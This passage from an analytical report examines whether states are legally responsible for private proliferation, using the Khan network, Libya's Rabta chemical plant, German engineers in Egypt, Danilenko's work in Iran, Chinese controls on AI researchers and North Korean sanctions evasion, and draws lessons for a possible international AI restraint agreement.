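The **buyers** were in a worse position. Iran, Libya and North Korea were all parties to the NPT when the deliveries began, so they had promised to accept safeguards and not to seek help in making nuclear weapons. Libya had little defence, because it bought a warhead design along with its centrifuges. Iran could point to its treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy, but it had concealed equipment and materials from inspectors. In each case a government body placed the orders, so the purchases were clearly attributable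 to the state.

The **supplier countries** had joined the NPT too, but it did not bind their companies. Each party undertakes "not to provide" the listed equipment, and a government could answer that it had provided nothing. Many supplier countries also belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose export rules are voluntary, and Malaysia had only weak national controls. An accuser could at most have argued that Germany or Switzerland had failed to supervise its exporters, and the NPT does not clearly require governments to do so.

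Pakistan, whose laboratory supplied the technology, had made no relevant treaty promise, and the states that had made one could deny responsibility for the traders. An AI restraint agreement would have a similar gap if a country with a leading laboratory or chip industry did not join.

### Why Washington accepted the rogue account

On 3 February 2004, the day before Khan's televised confession, the White House spokesman said Musharraf had assured Washington that Pakistan's government was not involved. The United States was then relying on Pakistan against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* found that the administration had largely gone along with Pakistan's refusal to let American intelligence officers question Khan. The administration was also asking Congress for $698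 million in aid to Pakistan for 2006, part of a five-year, $3 billion package.

Washington probably had a legal reason as well. Since the 1970s American law had barred aid to countries that transferred enrichment technology, unless Washington waived the ban. A public finding that the Pakistani state had sold centrifuges would have put aid to Pakistan at risk. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had earlier refused to acknowledge officially that Turkish companies were supplying Pakistan, because doing so would have required it to cut off military aid to Turkey, a NATO ally. Washington's public position is therefore poor evidence of what its intelligence agencies believed.

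American sanctions took the same approach. In January 2009 the United States sanctioned 13 people and three companies from eight countries, including Khan, Tahir, Lerch, Geiges and Tradefin (US State Department, *Nonproliferation Sanctions*, 2009). It barred them from federal contracts, imposed import bans and export credit limits on most of them, and froze the property of ten. The announcement called them "private entities", although Khan had run a state laboratory and Mohammed Farooq had been in charge of its foreign procurement. In a leaked cable on the decision, the US State Department (2009) gave an assurance that the sanctions did not apply to Pakistan's government.

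The United States had been less careful in April 1998, when it sanctioned Khan's laboratory itself over missile imports from North Korea. The narrower approach of 2009 let Washington act against individuals without proving that Pakistan had broken any obligation. The State Department said Pakistan also cooperated in closing the network down. But no government had to test the official story to impose the sanctions. Washington lifted those on Tahir in December 2019, according to the US State Department's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions* (2019).

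### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council tried to close the legal gap by adopting Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It acted under the part of the UN Charter that allows it to bind every member, so the new duties also applied to states outside the NPT. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

The resolution bars states from supporting private actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass and enforce laws against such attempts. States must also control related materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licensing, including for goods in transit. These rules would have covered the Malaysian factory and the warehouses in Dubai.

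The resolution came too late to apply to Khan's sales, but its duties would also have covered him. It defines a non-state actor as anyone who acts without a state's lawful authority, which includes an official who secretly sells his laboratory's centrifuges. His government could therefore not have excused itself by calling him a rogue, and would still have had to answer for how well it had controlled him.

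The resolution requires governments to regulate private conduct but does not attribute that conduct to them. Hajira Asaf Khan, in *Illicit Trade in Nuclear Black Market and Present-Day Challenges*, written for a Pakistani institute, goes further than the text and reads it as making each state responsible for any illicit nuclear trade through its territory. A smuggler's success would be evidence of poor controls, but the accuser would still have to show that the state had failed to adopt or enforce "appropriate effective" measures, a phrase the Council left undefined.

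The clearest signs of compliance are new laws. Pakistan's parliament passed an export control law in September 2004 with sentences of up to 14 years. Malaysia revised its law only in 2010, after considerable foreign pressure. Enforcement has been less convincing. Hajira Asaf Khan points out that Wisser, a German businessman in the South African part of the network, and Geiges received only nominal sentences, and she blames American interference for the loss of vital evidence in the Swiss case against the Tinners. The committee that oversees the resolution relies on governments to comply voluntarily and submit reports, and it does not investigate smuggling, prosecute anyone or impose sanctions.

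Some developing countries also object to how the duties came about. The London dossier acknowledged that the resolution has a credibility problem among states that think such obligations should come from treaty negotiations. This may help explain why some governments have been slow to spend money on enforcement.

RUSI observes that no network like Khan's has come to light in the two decades since the *BBC China* seizure. The resolution probably deserves little credit for that, because Iran and North Korea kept buying what they needed through their own procurement networks. It is still a precedent for binding countries that refuse to sign an AI agreement, but the Security Council could pass a similar one only if none of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, vetoed it.

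## West German companies and Libya's chemical weapons plant

In the 1980s a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, led the construction of a poison gas factory at Rabta, south of Tripoli. The United States accused the West German government of letting this happen. No evidence has emerged that the government ordered or wanted the plant, but it had received warnings for years. It broke international law only if it had a duty to act on those warnings, and in the 1980s hardly any treaty imposed one.

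### Pharma 150

Imhausen used a medicine factory in Hong Kong as cover for the Libyan plant. In November 1984 it agreed to sell the know-how for a pharmaceutical plant to a Hong Kong company called Pen Tsao for 32.4 million marks, according to the federal government's later report to parliament (Bundesregierung 1989). Pen Tsao was a front. Zanders (1990) writes in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* that Imhausen had set it up and that it shared an office with Imhausen's largest shareholder. Imhausen also built a real factory on a Hong Kong industrial estate. The Hong Kong and Libyan projects were both called Pharma 150, so a drawing or an invoice could refer to either.

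Ihsan Barbouti, a businessman close to Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, placed the orders for Rabta through his company, IBI, which had offices in London and Frankfurt. In Antwerp, the trader Jozef Gedopt allegedly falsified freight papers for a ship that apparently took building materials and chemicals to Tripoli, though its declared destination was Hong Kong. Belgium then required no permit for such chemicals in transit and accepted "Destination sea" as an entry on the forms. Some suppliers seem to have been deceived. Toshiba delivered a power station believing that the Libyans were building a desalination plant.

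The West German state itself was linked to the project through Salzgitter Industriebau, an engineering company in the state-owned Salzgitter group. Imhausen hired it in 1984 to plan pipework and electrical systems, and two later orders brought the total to about 8 million marks. Salzgitter maintained that its plans had always been for a site in Hong Kong. Then its auditors found a letter from Imhausen, dated 25 February 1985, with a telex containing the word "rabta" or "rasta". Management suggested that the five employees on the project had overlooked the word or taken it for the name of a transformer station. Salzgitter's engineers also inspected the factory in Hong Kong and found it did not match their plans.

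An innocent misreading is possible, but a former IBI manager told customs investigators that Salzgitter had planned the whole plant, and according to Zanders the two companies had met several times about the construction in Libya.

The building plans suggest that Rabta did not make medicines, although Libya always said it did. The plans included airtight doors and windows, gas-proof walls between the production and control areas, and a neighbouring metal works that was probably meant for shells and bombs.

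### What Bonn knew

On 15 November 1988 William Webster, director of the CIA, told Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, that Imhausen and IBI were involved in the plant at Rabta. Kohl promised a quick investigation. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 1 January 1989, and the next day customs auditors began examining Imhausen. By 5 January they had found no sign of illegal exports to Libya. Genscher declared that Bonn would resist American attempts to hold it responsible, as JTA's *Germans to Investigate Firms Connections to Libyan Plant* reported. About a week after the first inquiry cleared Imhausen, government sources conceded that the American allegations were "not groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya*.

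Parliament demanded a written account of who had known what. The government delivered it on 15 February, and it disclosed intelligence reports that had been secret until then:

- **April 1980:** The BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, reported that unnamed East and West German experts were helping Libya to develop a plant for chemical weapons. It thought this might be an ordinary chemical factory.
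- **July 1985:** The embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that Imhausen had a contract in Hong Kong, that a German state-owned company was taking part and that the real destination was Libya. The export licensing office found that Imhausen had applied for no licences. The BND had no information of its own.
- **August 1987:** Satellite pictures convinced the BND that the plant at Rabta was very probably for chemical weapons.
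- **January 1988:** The embassy in Tripoli reported claims that German companies were involved. A day later the BND wrote that, as far as it knew, no West German company was.
- **May 1988:** The American embassy named Imhausen in a diplomatic note. The finance ministry decided against an audit because the note did not specify the goods.
- **July 1988:** A friendly intelligence service named Imhausen, Pen Tsao and IBI. Customs investigators began covert inquiries in August.

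Kohl himself first heard of the matter on 20 October 1988.

Jesse Helms, a Republican US senator, counted 24 reports on Libyan chemical weapons by the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, from before the story became public. In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, Helms (1989) concluded that officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. His count overstates how much warning the government had, because several of the reports named the wrong site. For five years the BND believed that Libya was making mustard gas at Abu Kammash, on the coast, and it withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. JTA's *W Germany Confesses Now Says It Knew of Gas Plant in 1980* also overstates the admission, since the 1980 entry mentions neither Rabta nor any German company.

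The tip from Moscow is much more damaging because it correctly identified the company, the cover story and the destination three years before customs investigators took up the case. Officials followed it up, but the licensing office checked only whether Imhausen had applied for a licence, and a company hiding a project was unlikely to apply for one. Investigators may also have lost evidence because of the delay. The BND later heard that Imhausen employees had taken documents abroad in spring 1988, after a newspaper report about Libya's plant.

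The government insisted that it had never tolerated the exports, even tacitly, and that it could not take legal action against citizens on mere suspicion. But it conceded that it could probably have acted earlier if its agencies had pooled their information. Zanders describes a licensing office where about 80 people handled some 80,000 applications a year. He also cites a German court that treated an arms exporter leniently because the company had learned from experience that the government was not very intent on enforcing its controls.

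### A trial under weak laws

Imhausen mainly exported knowledge, which West German law barely covered. Nobody needed a licence to send plans for a chemical plant to Hong Kong or Libya, and a German engineer who helped to build a chemical weapons factory abroad committed no crime. In November 1988 the foreign ministry advised Genscher that the government could not stop Germans from working at Rabta even if it confirmed they were there. An AI agreement that controlled chips but not engineers would leave a similar gap.

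Prosecutors opened a formal investigation on 13 January 1989, and in May the police arrested Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, who had resigned as head of the company in March. He pleaded guilty in June 1990 to export and tax offences, and a court in Mannheim sentenced him to five years in prison. Time's *West Germany the Wages of Death* reports that he made $12 million from the contract and admitted realising soon after he took it that the plant was for nerve gas. But JTA's *Executive Admits He Knew in 1986 Firm Helped Libya with Poison* reports that he still maintained the plant was for medicines. Three of his employees received lighter sentences in 1991, the longest 16 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

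On the day it reported to parliament, the government adopted plans for stricter export laws. Exporters would need a licence to share chemical-plant know-how with countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial states. The number of controlled chemicals would roughly double, to 17. Germans who helped make chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world would face two to 15 years in prison.

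Some of the new rules took effect on 1 April 1989. The rest missed their January 1990 deadline, and critics accused Kohl's own Christian Democrats of stalling. The ban on helping with such weapons abroad became law only in November 1990, too late for the Imhausen trial. The ban did not end the trade with Libya. DW's *German Sentenced Over Libyan Weapons Deal* (2008) reports a two-year suspended sentence for a man who had supplied equipment for poison gas production during the 1990s. Two accomplices had gone to prison in 1997.

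### Was West Germany responsible?

**Direction or control** is the easiest test to apply. No published evidence shows that an official instructed Imhausen or controlled any part of its work. Even Helms, who accused the West German government of ignoring the exports, did not accuse it of ordering them.

**State ownership** makes Salzgitter a harder case. As with Iran's state-owned oil company, an accuser would have to prove that the government used its position as owner, in this case to get the plant designed. The finance ministry had a representative on Salzgitter Industriebau's supervisory board and could have passed instructions through that person. When the scandal broke, the ministry questioned the representative, searched its own files and reported that it had found no mention of Libya. The ministry was investigating itself, but nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

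The facts support a charge of **failure to act on warnings** much more strongly. Customs could audit any exporter's books without suspecting an offence, and did about 1,500 foreign-trade audits a year. The government's argument that it had only suspicions therefore explains why it did not prosecute Imhausen in 1985, but not why it did not check the company's books. The gaps in its export law would not have been a defence either.

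However, West Germany had hardly any international obligation to breach. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but not making them or selling the means to make them. In 1954 West Germany had promised its Western European allies not to manufacture chemical weapons on its own territory, and an allied agency inspected its chemical industry, but Rabta was in Libya. The West German government's report describes the promise more broadly, as a binding renunciation of manufacture, transfer and use. Even on that reading, Imhausen had passed on plans and equipment, not weapons, and a state's promise not to transfer something does not clearly oblige it to stop companies from doing so. West Germany also belonged to the Australia Group, in which Western countries coordinated their controls on chemical exports, but this was an informal arrangement.

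The general duty from *Corfu Channel* would not have helped an accuser much either, because no treaty then in force banned Libya from building such a plant. West Germany was therefore probably not responsible under international law, although it had handled the warnings badly.

The United States was able to put pressure on West Germany without a legal claim. It shared intelligence, then made the matter public. According to Zanders, when the reforms stalled, it refused to relax some Western restrictions on exports to communist countries.

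### Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, created the obligation that was missing in the Rabta affair. Its parties promise never to make, acquire or transfer chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VII then requires each party to apply these prohibitions to private persons:

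- On its territory, and anywhere else under its jurisdiction, it must forbid people and companies to do what the Convention forbids to states, and it must make this a crime.
- It must not permit such activity in any place under its control.
- It must extend its criminal law to its own nationals who do these things anywhere in the world.

Parties must also give each other legal assistance. Such a duty could have helped the German investigators in January 1989. Switzerland and Hong Kong insisted on formal requests before allowing any inquiries at Imhausen's partner companies, and the Belgian authorities at first refused to let the Germans help examine Gedopt's papers.

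If Article VII had bound West Germany in 1984, the country would have been in breach before Imhausen shipped anything, because its law let Germans help build a chemical weapons plant abroad. An accuser could have pointed to that gap in the criminal code instead of having to prove who gave orders to whom or what the BND knew.

If a party has the laws Article VII requires and enforces them, a chemist who secretly makes sarin commits a crime, but the party has not necessarily broken the Convention. To hold the state responsible for the sarin itself, an accuser would still have to attribute the chemist's conduct to it under the general rules. Article VII requires "necessary measures" but sets no minimum penalty or number of inspectors, so a dispute about a badly enforced law would be harder to settle than one about a missing law. The duty to punish acts abroad covers only natural persons, though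 a party may extend it to companies.

Libya joined the Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, according to the German defence ministry's factsheet *Vernichtung von Chemikalien aus dem früheren libyschen Chemiewaffenprogramm in Deutschland*. Many parties have been slow to pass even the basic laws. Around 2020, roughly three-fifths of the 193 parties had legislation covering all the initial measures that the Convention's organisation in The Hague checks for, and nearly a fifth had reported none. By then the Convention had been in force for more than two decades, and Resolution 1540 had imposed overlapping duties on every UN member for well over a decade. Barbouti had branches, many of them only letterboxes, in most industrial countries. A broker like him could still look for a party whose criminal law did not reach him.

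## Scientists who work for another country

Imhausen sold its knowledge to Libya as a company, so auditors had contracts and invoices to search. A scientist can sell similar knowledge by taking a job abroad. The home state may not find out until the scientist has left, and under the general rules it is usually not responsible for the work.

### Home state and employer

Nationality alone does not make a private person's conduct an act of their state, so a German engineer's work in Cairo is not an act of Germany, but it may well be an act of Egypt. A military factory is a state organ, so its work is Egypt's conduct regardless of its engineers' nationality. An outside contractor's work is also Egypt's conduct if the contractor is carrying out Egypt's instructions.

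Even an official lent to another state may act for that state alone. In the *Chevreau* case, a British consul in Persia was temporarily running the French consulate when he lost some papers entrusted to him. The arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence in that role. According to the International Law Commission, experts whom a government sends abroad under a technical assistance programme are usually not organs of the sending state.

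The decision to send an expert is still the home state's own act. If a treaty forbids governments to help others build a banned system, a ministry that sends an engineer to work on one breaks the treaty, even if the engineer's work is attributable only to the employer. When researchers leave on their own initiative, the home state is responsible only if it had a duty to stop them and failed to take reasonable steps.

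### German rocket engineers in Egypt

In 1962 Egypt surprised Israel by showing surface-to-surface missiles at a military parade. Egyptian industry could not have built them alone, and most of the project's skilled staff were German. Oren's *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), which draws on an internal history released by the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, describes them as mainly engineers and technicians rather than leading scientists. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und Todesstrahlen* (2016) reports that Austrians also worked on the programme, especially on military aircraft, and that their government was as passive about it as West Germany's.

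Wolfgang Pilz, the senior rocket designer, denied that his work was directed against Israel. He compared it to West Germans' work on aid projects in Egypt, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*. The comparison is weak, because the West German government ran the aid projects but had not sent the rocket engineers. The engineers worked for the Egyptian state, so the missiles were Egypt's responsibility, and no treaty then in force stopped Egypt from building them. Israel therefore had a political complaint against West Germany, but hardly a legal one.

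Israel demanded that Bonn end the work. Heinrich von Brentano, a former foreign minister who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, replied that he disapproved of it but that the constitution guaranteed "absolute freedom of movement". He added that the United States could not stop its citizens either, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Germany Cannot Prevent Scientists from Working for Nasser, Leader Says*.

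Both statements were doubtful. In 1957 West Germany's Constitutional Court had upheld a decision to refuse the politician Wilhelm Elfes a passport, and ruled that ordinary laws could limit the freedom to leave the country. And in 1963 a member of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, said in a speech there that the United States and Italy already had laws to prevent such work abroad. The speech appears in *Völkerrechtliche Praxis der Bundesrepublik Deutschland im Jahre 1963* (1965), a survey of West Germany's practice in international law.

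Parliament tried to give the government similar powers. A first proposal would have extended the domestic ban on making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to Germans abroad. Leading members doubted that it would work and dropped it in May 1963, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bonn Drops Plans to Deter German Scientists from Working for Egypt* (1963). On 28 June the Bundestag nevertheless voted unanimously to ask the government for a bill that would let it stop Germans from helping to make weapons of mass destruction, or the missiles to carry them, in other countries.

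Fritz Erler, a Social Democrat, supported the request but said that, given Germany's past, no government should gain a general power over what free citizens did at home or abroad.

Ten months later there was still no bill. According to the minutes of the Bundestag's *124. Sitzung* (1964), the interior minister, Hermann Höcherl, explained that the law was supposed to implement an article of the constitution that bans preparations for a war of aggression, but lawyers could not agree on what such a war was. He had twice tried to change the passport rules instead and had met resistance from all sides. Erler asked why the definition had not prevented parliament from licensing weapons production at home. Höcherl replied that the constitutional article was broader than the weapons law.

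The legal problem was real but may not have been the whole explanation. Another member complained that finished drafts had been before the cabinet for months. When a third asked whether the foreign ministry was worried about relations with Arab countries, Höcherl told him to ask the foreign ministry. Germany did not make it a crime to help with such weapons abroad until after the Rabta affair.

### Israel's covert campaign

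Without waiting for Bonn to act, the Mossad secretly read the engineers' mail and sent them explosive parcels, which sometimes wounded secretaries or laboratory assistants instead. Its agents also abducted Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that supplied the missile project. According to The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, they sedated him and put him on a flight from Marseille to Israel, while a man who looked like him left a false trail across South America.

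A Swiss court convicted two men, one of them Israeli, of threatening the daughter of Hans Goercke, another rocket expert, to make him come home.

Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, later told the agency's historians that he had not told his prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, about the operation. It would still be attributable to Israel, because an intelligence service is a state organ. The abduction and the parcel bombs violated the sovereignty of the countries where they took place. West Germany had probably broken no obligation by letting the engineers leave, so Israel bore greater legal responsibility.

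### Why the engineers went home

The engineers left in stages. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reports that when Goercke and at least four others returned to West Germany, Egypt approved more foreign currency to expand the programme. Pilz later refused to renew his contract and left Cairo secretly. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them* describes him as the last of the senior scientists to leave.

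The largest reported departure came around 1965, when West Germany and Israel established diplomatic relations. At least 80 Germans left Egypt's rocket and jet programmes and went home within five months. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets* gives three reasons: the quarrel between Egypt and West Germany had hurt morale, Egypt was running out of hard currency to pay their salaries, and the German government and industry were offering them money to return.

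Job offers therefore probably mattered, though they came when Egypt was struggling to pay. Parliament passed none of the proposed laws, so they cannot have forced anyone home, but they may have made some engineers worry about their future in Germany. The effect of the violence is also unclear. Egypt never got the missiles it wanted, but even the Mossad's historians were not sure the campaign had been worth it and thought the threat might have been exaggerated.

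### Vyacheslav Danilenko and Iran

On 8 November 2011 the IAEA reported "strong indications" that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives research. In one type of nuclear weapon, a shell of high explosive squeezes the core. The shell must go off at almost the same instant over its whole surface. Iran had worked on a system to set off the explosive this way and on high-speed equipment to measure the result. An unnamed government had told the agency that the expert had spent much of his career in his home country's nuclear weapons programme.

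The IAEA did not name the scientist. *Iran's Work and Foreign Assistance on a Multipoint Initiation System* (Albright, Brannan and colleagues, 2011) identified him from other IAEA documents as Vyacheslav Danilenko, born in 1934. In February 2010, a German newspaper had described him without naming him.

Danilenko had worked for three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons centre. He left in 1989 or 1991, moved to Ukraine and started a company in Kyiv that used explosions to make nanodiamonds, tiny synthetic diamonds for industry. By the mid-1990s the business was struggling. In mid-1995 he offered his expertise to the Iranian embassy. At the end of the year Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, the head of Iran's Physics Research Center, contacted him and signed a contract with him. Danilenko worked in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. The IAEA confirmed his presence there through three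 sources, including Danilenko himself.

What he did there is much less certain. He told the IAEA that he had lectured and built an explosive firing cylinder that was not designed for spherical experiments. He also said he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes. He told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, "I am not a nuclear physicist", and denied having founded Iran's nuclear programme. Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA had not accused him of either.

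His denial deserves limited weight. David Albright told RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, that Danilenko risked arrest under Russian security laws if he admitted sharing what he had learned in his Soviet work. But the case against him is circumstantial. One of his papers described a measuring technique that closely resembled one in material a government had given the IAEA about Iran's system. His son-in-law reportedly told the agency that Danilenko had supervised construction of a steel chamber for explosives tests.

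The news agency Inter Press Service argued that Danilenko had only ever worked on nanodiamonds. Gorwitz replied in *Vyacheslav Danilenko Background, Research and Proliferation Concerns* that his publications showed work on inward-moving explosions of the kind used in nuclear weapons. The two fields overlap, since Soviet nanodiamond research began as secret work inside the weapons centre. A specialist could have taught Iran something useful for a bomb while working on a real diamond project. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's detonation technology was relevant to a nuclear weapon and to a small number of other uses.

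### Why Russia was not responsible

No government is known to have brought a claim against Russia over Danilenko, and such a claim would have been difficult to make. He was born in Russia but held a Ukrainian passport, lived in Kyiv and ran a private company there, so it is unclear whether Russia was his home state. No published evidence shows that any official in Moscow or Kyiv sent him, instructed him or approved the contract.

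Danilenko's Soviet career does not make his home state responsible for his later work abroad. The rule on unauthorised official acts covers only people acting in an official capacity, and he had left his post years earlier. Khan, by contrast, sold machines from a state laboratory that he still ran. If knowledge gained in state service were enough, a government would be responsible for what its former scientists did for the rest of their lives.

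Under the NPT, Russia may not "in any way" help a state without nuclear weapons to make them, so it would have been in breach if a ministry had knowingly sent Danilenko to do this. But the treaty does not clearly require a government to stop a former employee who lives in another country from helping. Resolution 1540 was adopted about two years after Danilenko left Iran.

Iran's position is simpler because Shahmoradi led a secret part of the state's nuclear programme, so the contract counts as Iran's conduct. If the contract was meant to help Iran build a nuclear weapon, Iran broke its promise under the NPT not to seek such help.

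### Paying weapons scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. The center paid grants directly to former weapons scientists for civilian research, usually at the institutes where they already worked. Over the next two decades tens of thousands of people took part.

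A sister centre in Kyiv began work only in late 1995, after Danilenko had approached the Iranians. Even if it had opened earlier, it might not have reached him, because he had left his institute for private business.

The best evidence on the effect of such grants is *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber's survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. This suggests that the grants helped, but people may not do what they say they would consider, and those who won grants may already have had better prospects at home.

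Critics also pointed out that many recipients did the civilian work part-time and kept their jobs at weapons institutes, so the grants may have helped keep those institutes running. Russia left the centre in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

Such payments don't change who is responsible for a scientist who leaves, but they would help a government show that it had taken reasonable steps. They would be hard to copy for AI researchers. A modest grant mattered to a Russian physicist in 1995 because the state had stopped paying a living wage, whereas leading AI researchers can choose between very large private offers.

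### Chinese limits on AI researchers

China has relied more on restrictions. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. Around the same time *The Information*, an American technology publication, reported that the AI company DeepSeek was holding the passports of some of its staff.

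These accounts rely on unnamed sources. They describe official advice and a company's practice, and do not show that China has a general law against AI researchers leaving.

The dispute over Manus is better documented. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its Chinese founders launched it in March 2025, and their company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. That summer the company laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta, the American owner of Facebook, completed its purchase of Butterfly Effect in late December for about $2 billion.

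On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal with other departments (Caixin, *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal*, 2026). In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had called two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country during the review.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. Its one-line statement cited only "laws and regulations" (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Beijing reportedly gave the companies several weeks to reverse the sale and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state (The Next Web, *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*).

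The separation took longer than that. In August Manus announced that it would delete some customers' data from the period since the purchase. By early September it was operating independently again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Its ownership appears less settled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, might become the largest shareholder, but this is thin evidence.

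China's order was an act of the Chinese state. It did not make Manus's conduct attributable to China, because blocking a company's sale is different from directing its work. The order showed that Beijing could undo the completed sale of a Singapore-based company to an American buyer.

### Does the power to stop people bring responsibility?

Suppose Chinese researchers moved to Singapore and built a system there that an AI restraint agreement prohibited. Another party to the agreement might argue that China is responsible because it could have stopped them from leaving. A government that cannot stop its researchers from leaving would bear less responsibility.

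The Bosnian case supports part of this argument, because Serbia's influence over the killers was one reason it had to act. But Serbia had also promised to prevent genocide and must have seen the risk. China would likewise need a duty to prevent the prohibited work, and some reason to know that these researchers were likely to do it. Its power over the border would not meet the test of effective control, since officials can let people leave without directing what they do afterwards.

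**Freedom of movement** limits what other states can demand. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on such freedoms, protects the right to leave any country, including one's own. It allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security. An exit ban on one researcher who is about to join an illegal project could meet that standard, but an exit ban on everyone who works in AI almost certainly could not. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so its treaty obligations here are weaker than those of most states.

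The Court said in the Bosnian case that a state need only act within the limits of international law. A government bound by the Covenant therefore does not fail in due diligence by refusing to impose exit bans. If such bans became the expected standard of care, repressive governments could also present them as compliance with an AI agreement. Erler had a similar worry in 1963.

**Researchers can also share knowledge without travelling.** A researcher barred from leaving the country can still give advice by video call, publish a paper or send code. An exit ban may therefore achieve little, and an accuser would struggle to show that one would have prevented the breach. Without that proof, the accuser could still win a claim for failure to prevent, but might be denied compensation, as Bosnia was.

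But this objection is easy to overstate. Egypt needed German engineers in Cairo and looked for replacements when they left. Some skills are hard to pass on in writing, and managing a very large training run may be one of them. If so, stopping a few experienced people could delay a project even if all the relevant papers were public.

The argument for holding a government responsible is strongest when it knows that a particular researcher is leaving for a prohibited project and can lawfully intervene. If the agreement requires it to prevent such work and it does nothing, it has breached its own duty, even though the researcher's work is still attributed to someone else. China would find it hard to claim that it had no means to act if it had already stopped two founders from leaving the country over a commercial sale.

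## Companies that helped North Korea evade UN sanctions

Since 2006 the UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. These sanctions bind every UN member, so a government that lets traders on its territory break them may itself be in breach, even if no official directed the traders. In the Rabta affair, accusers had no such duty to rely on. Even so, governments have mostly punished companies and their managers rather than states. Much of the evasion runs through China and Russia, either of which can veto a stronger response by the Council.

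### What every state must do

The UN Security Council last tightened the sanctions substantially on 22 December 2017, after a North Korean missile launch. Its *Resolution 2397* (2017) requires states to prohibit trade in listed goods with North Korea "through their territories or by their nationals", or on ships that fly their flag. The banned goods include industrial machinery, vehicles and metals. North Korea may import no more than 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year from all suppliers combined.

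A duty to "prohibit" works much like Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so one smuggled cargo does not prove that a state breached it. The rule on ships is more exact. A state must seize, inspect and impound a ship in one of its ports if it has reasonable grounds to believe the ship took part in banned trade. It may do the same in its territorial waters. An accuser would have to show what the port authorities knew, so a government that wants a ship impounded should give them its evidence first.

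The rule on workers is the strictest. Every state had to send home all North Koreans earning income in its jurisdiction by 22 December 2019, with a few exceptions, such as people whom refugee law protects. The rule requires a result by a deadline, while due diligence requires only reasonable efforts. An accuser has to show that workers without an exemption were still earning wages after the deadline. It does not matter whether a ministry, a factory owner or a labour broker brought them in. A tribunal might excuse a state for missing some workers who hid from the authorities, but probably not for missing thousands in registered factories.

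### Tankers and remote workers

From June 2009 to April 2024, a UN Panel of Experts investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions. The UN Secretary-General appointed its eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. They reported to the Security Council's sanctions committee for North Korea, on which all 15 Council members sit.

Much of the illegal oil arrives by ship-to-ship transfer. A tanker loads its cargo openly, meets a North Korean ship at sea and pumps the oil across. The North Korean ship may have switched off the transponder that broadcasts its position. In its last report, in March 2024, the Panel counted 87 deliveries by North Korean tankers up to the end of September 2023. By then, North Korea had probably imported two or three times its annual limit, as 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on an American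 website about North Korea, points out. This was probably the sixth year in a row that the country had exceeded the limit.

The limit depends on honest reporting. Suppliers must notify the committee of their deliveries every 30 days, and once the total reaches 95 percent of the limit, the committee's secretary tells all states to stop deliveries. Cargo moved between ships at night goes unreported, so it is not counted in the total. Fifty-five states called for action over deliveries above the limit, according to 38 North, but Russia and China blocked it.

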